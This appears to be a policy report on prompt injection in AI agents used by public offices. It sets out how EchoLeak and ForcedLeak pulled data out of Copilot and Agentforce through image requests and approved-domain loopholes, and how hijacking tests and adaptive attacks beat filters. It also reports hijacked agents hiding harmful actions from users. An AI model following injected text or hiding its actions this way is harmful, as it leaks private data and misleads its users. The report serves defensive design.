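When a claimant writes, "Please pay my benefit into this new account," the letter is both data about an account and a request that the office has to deal with. The office needs to act on such requests, so it can't defend against injection by forbidding the agent to do anything requested in a document. That rule would also stop the office from changing an address, registering an appeal or closing the claim of someone who has found work, because people ask for all of these things in documents.

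A workable rule has to be narrower. The operator decides beforehand what the agent does with each kind of request. If a letter asks to change a claimant's bank account, the agent might record the request, confirm it with the claimant through the phone number already on file, and only then change the account. The letter can start this procedure but can't alter it, so an agent that follows the procedure is following its operator, even though a stranger's command triggered it.

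Small changes to the letter test the definition:

- **A thief sends the same letter in the claimant's name.** This is fraud. The agent is right to start the procedure, and the phone call should expose the thief.
- **The thief adds that an official has already confirmed the account, and the agent skips the call.** This is prompt injection, although the letter contains no new command. The operator's procedure accepts a confirmation only from the office's own records, and the agent let a letter replace it. A filter that searches for commands would miss the sentence.
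- **An honest claimant in a hurry writes that there is no need to phone, and the agent skips the call.** Nobody has attacked the office, so this falls outside the definition. The office should still treat it as the same fault, because an agent that drops a check for an impatient claimant will probably drop it for a thief.

In August, Koebler (2026) reported in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that an American litigant had hidden instructions to AI systems in a court document. According to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026), the man was suing the New York Bariatric Group and wrote the instructions in white three-point type. They told any AI that processed the filing to agree with it. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and took away his right to file electronically. The attempt is believed to be the first of its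 kind on a US court.

Anyone who files a court document is asking for a ruling in their favour, so a lawyer who made the same request in visible text would only be doing their job. The request was abusive because it was addressed to a machine and hidden from the people in the case. Hiding text in this way is therefore good evidence of bad intent, but an office can't rely on attackers to do it, since the thief's false confirmation was in plain view.

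### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Security specialists often explain prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection, one of the best-known attacks on websites. Programs use the language SQL to query many databases. A badly written program pastes whatever a visitor types, such as a name, directly into an SQL command. If the visitor types database commands instead, the database runs them, and the attacker may be able to read or change everything in it.

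David C gives an example of prompt injection in a recruitment system where a model scores CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve it. Like the website's attacker, the applicant is trying to get the system to carry out data as an instruction. The NCSC once encouraged this comparison, suggesting two years before David C's article that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

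David C argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection had become dangerous, because SQL injection has a complete fix and prompt injection may never have one. The fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query, in which the program gives the database a command with a blank for the visitor's name and supplies the name separately. The database has already settled what the command does, so whatever the visitor typed can only be treated as a name. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the command and the visitor's text as one sequence of tokens.

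The difference affects how an office manages the risk. David C wants managers to assume that some attacks will get through and to limit what the agent can do when they succeed. A manager who treats prompt injection like SQL injection will instead wait for a patch and consider the matter closed once the supplier has installed it. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older term for a program that someone tricks into misusing its privileges. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where an office can't tolerate the remaining risk.

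His argument about the technology depends on how current models work, and researchers are trying to change that. *ASIDE* proposes rotating the embeddings of data, so that the word "pay" is represented by different numbers in a letter than in an instruction. This gives the model a signal, from its first layer onwards, of which text is data and which is instruction. Models built this way kept the two apart better than ordinary models, even without special safety training. This is progress, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does, because the model still only predicts what comes next.

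The claimant's letter gives a more lasting reason to doubt the comparison. Even if a perfect boundary told the agent which words came from the claimant, the agent would still have to decide which of the claimant's requests to carry out, and how. Databases avoid this problem because a name typed into a form is never a legitimate command, whereas much of the data a benefits office receives is legitimate requests.

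People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, after developers had built many websites without protection against it. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if organisations put language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Governments buy many of the same office products as businesses, and researchers have found serious injection flaws in them. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching the emails, files and chats they can open and adding whatever seems relevant to its context window. Only employees can use it, but an outsider can get text into the context window by sending an employee an email.

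The security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked. The researchers sent an email that contained instructions but never mentioned AI. They worded it as if for the human recipient, which got it past the filter Microsoft had trained to catch injections. The email also covered many everyday office topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it.

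When an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot would fetch the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions, and pick out the most sensitive information in its context window. It would then put that information into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it would send the address, including the secret, towards the attacker's server. Microsoft had blocked images from unknown sites, but the researchers passed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. Specialists call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything.

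The attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context window, including earlier conversations and any emails or files it had retrieved. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the details became public. Customers did not have to install anything, and as far as Aim knows, no setting would have let them stop the attack before the fix.

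No criminal is known to have used EchoLeak. Microsoft told Aim that no customers were affected, and the US cyber security agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" in June 2025, according to the public vulnerability record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The only known theft was the researchers' own demonstration, although Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak was "weaponized" to steal data from a working product. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, partly because it did not count effects beyond Copilot.

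The programmer Simon Willison had seen similar attacks on a dozen products. In a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, he names three conditions that together make such attacks possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send information out. Copilot met all three. The benefits office divides these conditions among its agents, but the case file connects the agents and so brings the conditions back together.

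### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

The second flaw was in Agentforce, the software that the IRS uses to search and summarise case files. The company Noma Security found it in a feature called Web-to-Lead, which lets a business put a form on its website and save the answers in its customer database. One field, much like the one where a claimant describes their circumstances, takes a free-text description and has room for long, complicated instructions.

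The Hacker News (2025) describes the attack in five steps. An attacker fills in the form and puts instructions in the description. Later, an employee asks Agentforce to process the new entry. The agent follows the attacker's instructions along with the employee's request, and searches the customer database for sensitive details. It then sends them to the attacker in a request for an image, as in EchoLeak. Salesforce allowed such requests only to approved web domains, but one had expired, and anyone could have bought it for about $5.

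The flaw put information about customers and prospects at risk. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes Noma's demonstration, in which the agent received instructions to collect email addresses. Noma rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and reported it on 28 July 2025. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and, on 8 September, began blocking its agents from sending output to any address not on an approved list. Noma published its findings on 25 September (Martin, 2025, *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*).

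Whether anyone used the flaw in an attack is less clear than with EchoLeak. The press accounts describe only Noma's demonstration, and Salesforce did not address the question in its statement to reporters. The IRS began its roll-out after the fix and may not need a sales form.

Both repairs fit David C's argument. Salesforce described its new control as protection for data "after a successful prompt injection", so the company expected injections to continue. The control blocked one way of getting data out, and researchers soon found another. In April, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reported that text in a public Agentforce form could make the agent email out customer records. A form in Microsoft's SharePoint allowed a similar attack through Copilot. Both companies patched these flaws too.

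### The threat to state and local governments

The Center for Internet Security is an American non-profit that helps state and local governments with cyber security. Its white paper *Prompt Injections* (2026) concludes that prompt injection attacks are probably a growing threat to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, because these governments have adopted AI widely, the tools are susceptible, and attackers intend to target them.

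There is good evidence that state employees widely use generative AI. In a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, 82% said employees used it in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. The figure covers any use of generative AI, so the share of states with agents that can change records is probably much smaller.

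There is less evidence of real attacks than the publicity suggests. The Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) refers to "real-world examples where attackers used prompt injections" to steal data and manipulate tools, but Help Net Security describes several of the report's examples as proofs of concept. In one, a coding assistant read a documentation page with hidden instructions and sent a secret key to an outside address. In another, called Morris II, an email made an AI assistant write more emails containing the same malicious text, so the attack could spread by itself.

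In a case outside the laboratory, a July 2025 update to Amazon's coding assistant for a popular programming tool contained a prompt with instructions to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Amazon issued a patch two days later. An office that screened every letter would still have received the prompt, because it came through a supplier's software update.

Later discoveries support the centre's view of attackers' intentions. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described emails that Barracuda, another security company, had found, written to deceive both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Government employees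 who use AI to summarise documents and answer email are an obvious target for such emails.

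## Defences against prompt injection and how well they work

Developers can make an agent harder to hijack by training its model and filtering what it reads, or they can limit what a hijacked agent can do. Training has made the best models far more resistant since 2024. But in a large public test in late 2025, at least some attacks succeeded against every model, so an office whose agents can access payment systems needs limits as well.

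Researchers usually judge a defence by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or scenarios in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The two shares can differ widely. If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts over ten scenarios and succeeds five times, always in the same scenario, the rate is 0.5% of attempts but 10% of scenarios.

### The CAISI hijacking tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published early measurements of agent hijacking in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests using AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. In each scenario the agent has a legitimate task and encounters material containing an attack. It counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

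The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which was then among the best models at resisting these attacks. The strongest attack already known succeeded in 11% of scenarios. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others, and the best one succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings without being adapted to them.

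Both measurements used the same model, so the 11% reflected the age of the attacks as much as the strength of the model. A department that receives a low figure from a vendor should ask who wrote the attacks and whether they wrote them for that model.

CAISI also measured the success rate for five of the attacker's goals separately. The average was 57%, but attacks succeeded much more often for some goals than for others, and the goals differed even more in the harm they would do. Attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer. Another goal was to send a harmless email to a stranger. A benefits office can't use an average over such different goals to estimate how likely its agent is to be tricked into changing a bank account.

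### The Gray Swan competition

A much larger test used people as the attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, and every model was hijacked at least once.

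The organisers wrote 41 scenarios for agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. The participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's closing message. In one scenario, an assistant checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. An attack hidden in a marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

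Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). But participants succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini in all 37.

These rates understate how often the agents did harm, because they exclude attacks that the agent mentioned to its user. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it in between 1% and 3% of attempts. The rate of harmful actions is the more relevant figure for a government office, because if a benefits agent pays a thief, the office loses the money whether or not the agent's closing message mentions the payment.

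The attackers also had an advantage in the test because they could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks. A fraudster writing to the benefits office would have to guess more, but public offices publish their forms and much of their procedure, so guessing may be easier than with a private company.

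Some attacks from the competition also worked against other models. The researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. This supports the concern that a single letter could hijack agents in many ministries, even if the ministries bought their models from different companies.

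A department can't solve prompt injection just by buying a more capable model. Across the 13 models, scores on a hard science test were only weakly related to resistance, and with so few models the relation could have been chance. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

All 13 models are now old, and most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Gray Swan has continued the competition with newer models and new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and a separate three-week contest in which people attack agent products as companies sell them.

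### Results in recent system cards

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the test reports released with new models. Each company uses different attacks and scenarios, so the figures are more useful for tracking one company's progress than for comparing companies.

Anthropic has published the most detail. According to VentureBeat, when Claude Opus 4.6 was operating a graphical interface, attacks succeeded in 17.8% of scenarios at the first attempt and in 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards around the model reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In April 2026 the equivalent single-attempt rate for Claude Mythos Preview was 0.43%, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of that model's card. In a test of web-browsing agents, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in one of 148 environments, compared with about 80% of them for Opus 4.6.

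Later models have continued the trend. Digital Applied (2026) reports a rate of 0.41%, apparently of attempts, for Claude Fable 5 in a coding test, compared with 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8. The attacker adjusted its wording over 200 attempts per scenario. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that model as significantly more robust to injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, the company gave figures for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found the same gap in the previous generation. A benefits office has to plan around the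 97.13% figure, or about one failure in 35 tests, because injections in letters and attachments are indirect.

Google has disclosed less. In its model card for Gemini 3, it claimed increased resistance to injection and compared the model with earlier ones, but VentureBeat found no absolute success rates in the card. The competition's transfer test gives some outside support for the claim. Of the attacks that had already beaten at least one model, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

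### Why a low rate may not be enough

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies this to the best and worst rates in the competition and to a rate of 0.1%.

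| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts. If one in a thousand of the benefits office's 40,000 daily claims carried an attack, the office would face 40 attempts a day, and about one would succeed every five days.

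Real attempts are not independent, and they don't all have the same chance of success. Suppose the office handles ten kinds of letter, and an attack works 5% of the time on one kind and never on the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.5%. After 1,000 attempts on each kind, the attacker has broken only one of the ten. Using the average, the formula gives a 99.3% chance of breaking any given kind. Whenever the chances are unequal, the formula overstates the share of scenarios that will eventually be broken.

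Several of the measurements show this effect. When CAISI ran its five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, an attack would almost never fail 25 times in a row, and the average would have been close to 100%. For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts near-certain success after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%. For Mythos Preview, *Section 8* gives about 0.1% at one attempt and 4.8% at 100, where the formula predicts 9.5%, although rounding in the 0.1% could explain most of that difference.

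This should only partly reassure the office, because an attacker can choose where to attack. An attacker who makes 100 attempts with the one weak kind of letter has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. A low average can therefore hide a procedure that any patient attacker can break, so the office needs a separate figure for each procedure that moves money or changes a bank account.

The formula also underestimates the risk after the first success, because attackers can reuse what worked. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks against the same models, and at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Finding a wording that beats Opus 4.5 took about 200 attempts on average, but getting it to work again takes about two.

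Attackers also do not need to send their early attempts to the office. Anyone can pay for access to the same commercial model, build a rough copy of the intake agent and practise on it. The office may then receive only the letter that works, so watching for a run of suspicious letters may not reveal the attack.

### Training and filters

Developers train models to ignore commands inside documents. In adversarial training, they also run a program that searches for wordings that the current model still obeys, train the model on those, and repeat. OpenAI did something like this for Atlas, its browser agent, after finding a new class of attacks in internal testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reported that the company still thought prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon.

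A filter is a separate program, usually a small language model, that checks text before the agent reads it or checks the agent's output. Filters are popular because an office can add one without changing the agent.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They argued that those evaluations were weak because researchers had reused old attacks or run generic attack programs that took no account of the defence. An adaptive attacker instead designs the attack around the defence. The paper's main automated method tries candidate wordings on the defended model, scores the results, and has another language model rewrite the best wordings for the next round. The study also included a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

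Ten of the twelve defences deal with prompt injection, and the other two with jailbreaks. The table gives the results for those ten as shares of test cases.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted document | Above 95% |
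| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injected text | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injected text | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the document | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless task and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

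Against the older, fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had held the rate to as little as 1%, and MetaSecAlign to 2%.

The filters failed largely because the successful attacks were worded like ordinary office business. One presented deleting a file as a company rule for rescheduling meetings. A filter strict enough to catch such sentences would also stop more honest letters to a benefits office, which are full of rules, conditions and requests. If the office's filter wrongly stopped 1% of claims, 400 people a day would wait longer for their money.

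The attackers in this study had advantages that a fraudster would lack. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power and, when testing filters, gave the attacking program the filter's confidence score after each try. A fraudster who posts a letter learns only whether a payment arrives, perhaps weeks later. But an attacker who can obtain the same model or filter can practise against it privately. Nasr and colleagues also reject secrecy as a basis for security, following the long-standing assumption that an attacker knows how a system works.

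These results are harder to reconcile with the recent system cards, which report attack success rates below 1% even under some adaptive attacks. The difference is partly due to better defences. Most of those in the study were added to older models, and developers now train resistance into the model on a much larger scale. It also arises because the cards rely heavily on automated attackers. On a subset of cases where Nasr and colleagues compared automated and human attacks, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. A low success rate for an automated attacker is good evidence of improvement, but skilled people would probably succeed more often.

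Filters are still worth having. Nasr and colleagues recommend them as one part of a defence because they stop crude and opportunistic attacks, which are likely to be most of what a benefits office receives. However, the office cannot assume that a filter or a well-trained model will always prevent its agent from being deceived.

### Designs that limit a deceived agent

The alternative is to follow David C's advice and limit what an agent can do once an attack has succeeded. Meta proposed a simple version in October 2025 under the name "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

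- it processes input that an attacker could have written;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change records or other systems, or communicate with the outside.

If a job needs all three, the agent has to be supervised by a person or subject to some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers attacks that change a record without leaking anything.

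The benefits office does badly under this rule, even though its permissions looked sensible. The intake agent reads letters, opens claimants' files and saves facts in them, so it has all three properties. So does the records agent, because the registers contain text supplied by the public. The payment agent never opens a letter, but it reads a case file containing text from both the letters and the registers.

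The payment agent is the easiest to fix. Ordinary software could pass it only an amount, a date and an account number, and reject anything else. These values could still be false, but in a fixed format they cannot contain an instruction. The intake agent is harder to fix because its job is to turn strangers' letters into entries in private files.

The rule is useful as a quick check in a design meeting, but an agent can pass it and still be dangerous. For example, an agent that reads letters and closes claims, with no access to private data, would have only two of the properties, but someone might still write a letter that gets it to close another person's claim.

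More detailed guidance came from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns that achieve this by taking away some of the agent's freedom:

- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A chat assistant could direct a claimant to the right form this way.
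- **Plan, then execute.** The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. A letter can affect what goes into a call, but can't add another one.
- **Map and reduce.** A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A malicious payslip can then spoil only its own answer.
- **Dual model.** One model plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text, while another reads the text and has no tools.
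- **Code, then execute.** The model writes a complete program for the job, and ordinary software runs it.
- **Context minimisation.** The software removes text from the context window when the agent no longer needs it, so that an instruction in a claimant's question can't influence the final answer.

The benefits office could use several of these together. All of them work best for jobs whose steps somebody can foresee.

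### The benefits office with CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known design that combines these ideas. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains that CaMeL joins Willison's dual-model pattern to an older computer security technique, in which software tracks where each piece of information came from and where it may go.

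This tracking is necessary because the dual-model pattern stops a letter from adding steps to the plan, but not from corrupting the values that the plan uses. If the plan is to pay the account named in the documents, a hidden line can supply the thief's account, and the system will pay the thief while still following its plan.

CaMeL has three main parts. A planning model receives the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted documents and extracts facts from them. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls. It labels every value with its sources and who may read it, and checks the labels against the operator's policies before each call.

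CaMeL usually takes its trusted request from the user. The benefits office can't trust its claimants, so the request has to come from the office itself, for example an instruction to process housing claim 5,112. Suppose this claim includes the tenancy agreement whose hidden line names another claimant and gives a new bank account for her.

1. **The planning model writes the program.** It sees the office's instruction and the claim number but none of the documents. Its program fetches the documents, extracts the rent, the landlord's name and the start date, opens the file for claim 5,112, queries the registers, calculates the entitlement, orders the payment and sends a notice.
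2. **The interpreter fetches the tenancy agreement and gives it to the quarantined model.** It asks for a number, a name and a date.
3. **The quarantined model reads the hidden line.** The line may well deceive it, but the model can't open a file or call a tool, and the form it has to fill in has no space for a bank account. The worst it can do is return a wrong rent, name or date.
4. **The interpreter labels the answers.** The rent now carries a note that it came from a document supplied by the claimant, and that only the office and this claimant may read it.
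5. **The program opens the claimant's file.** The claim number came from the office, so the hidden line can't redirect the program to the victim's file. The theft has already failed.
6. **The interpreter checks the payment.** The office's policy accepts an account number only from the register of bank accounts or from a completed change-of-account procedure. If a badly written program had taken the number from the tenancy agreement, the label would show it, and the interpreter would refuse the call.
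7. **The interpreter checks the notice.** Every value in it must be one that this claimant may read, so another person's details can't go out in the letter.

The planning model never receives the letter, so the program needs an extra step to handle a genuine request to change a bank account. It uses the quarantined model to sort each letter into one of a fixed set of categories, such as a new address, a new bank account or an appeal, and then starts the procedure for that category. A thief can write a letter that starts the change-of-account procedure, but no wording in the letter can remove the phone call to the claimant, because the call is part of the program. Anyone can start any of these procedures, so the office has to make sure that each is safe even when the sender isn't the claimant.

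The office would also have to store the labels with the values in the case file, or replace its three agents with one program that handles a claim from beginning to end. If the intake agent saved the rent as a bare number, the payment agent would have no record that it came from a letter, and the later checks would be useless.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this approach with a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which systems a program can reach. A sandbox that allows email would let an agent send stolen data in a plausible email, because it checks only whether the agent may send email. CaMeL's policies can block that email based on where its contents came from.

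The same paper finds a weakness in the use of Python, because even the restricted version has features that make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow through a program. For example, a document might cause an error that changes which step comes next. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends a simpler language built for the purpose, with limited loops and plain conditions.

CaMeL applies its policies just before each tool call, so it can stop a job halfway, perhaps with the file updated but the claimant not notified. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check the whole plan before it starts. The office could require an account check before any payment, and require every claim to end in a payment, a refusal or a referral to an official.

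### What the restrictions cost

An agent under these restrictions completes fewer tasks, mostly because of cases that nobody foresaw. A claimant's letter about rent may mention that her husband died last month, which affects her other benefits, her tax and the name on the tenancy. An ordinary agent could notice this and start the right procedures. Under CaMeL, the program must already have a category for the death or pass the letter to an official. If 5% of claims fitted no category, officials would receive 2,000 of them a day.

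The policies will also stop some legitimate payments. A claimant who has just changed banks may give the right account number in her letter while the register still has the old one. The office can refer such cases to staff or confirm them by phone, but both take time, and a claimant without savings can't wait long. Managers may then be tempted to loosen the policy that causes the most complaints, which could easily be the one that protects bank accounts.

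The loss depends heavily on the kind of work. The benefits office makes the same twelve tool calls for each routine claim, which suits a fixed plan. A fraud investigator has to read one document before deciding which to request next, so a plan written in advance would fail on many cases. An office could reasonably use CaMeL for payments and a freer agent for investigations, provided the freer agent can't change anything.

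For the most routine claims, the office might not need a planning model. If the program is the same every time, a programmer can write it once, colleagues can review it, and the language model only has to read the letters. That system is no longer an agent by the definition used here, because the model doesn't choose the actions. It would be cheaper to run and easier to secure.

### What these designs cannot stop

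A claimant who pays £600 in rent and submits a forged agreement for £900 passes every check in the walk-through. The program runs as planned, the label correctly records that the figure came from the claimant, and the right person receives too much money. An injected instruction can have the same effect without a visible forgery if it makes the quarantined model report £900 when the page shows £600. CaMeL confines the attack to the rent figure, but the decision depends on that figure.

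The labels do help the office decide what to verify. A policy could require the claimed rent to match the housing register, or send a claim to an official if the only evidence for a large payment is a document from the claimant. But some facts, such as how far a person can walk or whether two people live as a couple, have no independent record. The office may have to rely largely on what the claimant writes, and the labels can't show whether it is true.

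These designs give little protection when the agent only advises. In the American tax agency's fraud pilot, for example, a hidden instruction in a taxpayer's reply could make the agent's summary more favourable without causing any suspicious tool calls. CaMeL could label the summary as based on an untrusted reply, but the employee deciding the case already knows that. The most important defences here are the model's own resistance to injected instructions and an employee who reads the original reply.

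CaMeL also depends on the planning model seeing only trusted text, but that model has to read suppliers' tool descriptions. A malicious description could add a step to the plan before any letter arrives. The policies might still block that step, but only if their author had anticipated it. The office therefore has to vet tool descriptions as strictly as its own instructions.

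## Whose authority an agent acts with

The records agent in the benefits office can read six registers, and the claimants it serves can read almost nothing in them. The office needs the agent to have this wider access because it has to check facts that claimants can't look up themselves. But a claimant who can influence the agent's queries may learn things that the office would never tell her. Programmers knew about this problem long before language models existed, and called a program in this position a confused deputy.

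### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write to files in the compiler's own directory, which held both the statistics file and the company's billing records.

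One customer, who had no right to access the billing file, learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the notes. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and Tymshare. The compiler had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file.

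In a confused deputy attack, someone who lacks a privilege gets a program that has the privilege to use it for them. The program need not contain a bug in the usual sense. Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare granted the extra permission. An agent can go wrong in the same way if an administrator connects it to one more register, without any change to the agent itself.

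### A neighbour on the claim form

Suppose the housing claim form asks for the identity number of everyone in the household, because their incomes affect the award. A claimant lists her neighbour, whose number she has seen on a misdelivered letter. The records agent looks him up in the income register. The register checks the agent's key, which gives access to everybody's records, and returns his income. The figure goes into her case file, and the notice she receives lists the incomes the office counted. Even if the notice omitted his income, she might be able to work it out from the size of the award.

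The claimant entered a correctly formatted number in the right field, as Tymshare's customer did, and the agent followed its operator's instructions. A model immune to prompt injection would therefore have made the same query. Injection adds to the danger because a hidden instruction can trigger queries that the form has no field for.

If the claimant lists a husband who does live with her, the agent again uses a right that she lacks, but this time it does so for the office, which needs his income to calculate the award. There is no confused deputy unless the notice tells her more about him than she is allowed to know. If a thief copies the agent's key and queries the register directly, that is credential theft, because the agent took no part in it. If an official who is allowed to open the neighbour's file asks the agent for it out of curiosity, the official is misusing her own access.

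The husband's case causes the most trouble in practice. The office can't solve the problem by limiting the agent to what the claimant may see, because the agent then couldn't check the husband's income.

### The procurement scenario

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners illustrate the confused deputy with an invented organisation whose agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To save time, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on this agent's output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and exploits the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

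The logs delay discovery because each entry names the procurement agent, which was authorized to approve payments, so an auditor sees nothing odd. The entries are accurate, but they omit whoever caused the request. To expose the attack, the log would also have to record what the tool returned just before each approval and which purchase order the payment was for.

The scenario doesn't distinguish between two attacks that need different defences. If the tool can read the agent's key, the attacker can use the key directly, so the organisation should keep keys out of the reach of tools. If the attacker can only change what the tool returns, he has to get the agent to make the request. Only this second attack is a confused deputy attack in Hardy's sense, and hiding the key won't stop it.

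The same guidance gives a simpler example, in which an update agent can write to every company device so that it can install patches. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. The employee had no right to delete those logs, which might have been evidence against him.

### Three ways to give the records agent access

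The claim that lists the neighbour can serve as a test of three arrangements.

The simplest option is for the agent to use its own broad account. The office sets up one key to the income register that opens every citizen's record, so a request for a neighbour's income succeeds. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that organisations often leave such fixed keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

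Alternatively, the agent can query the register with the claimant's access rights. Those rights don't cover the neighbour's income, so the attack fails. But they don't cover her husband's income either, so the office can't process an honest claim.

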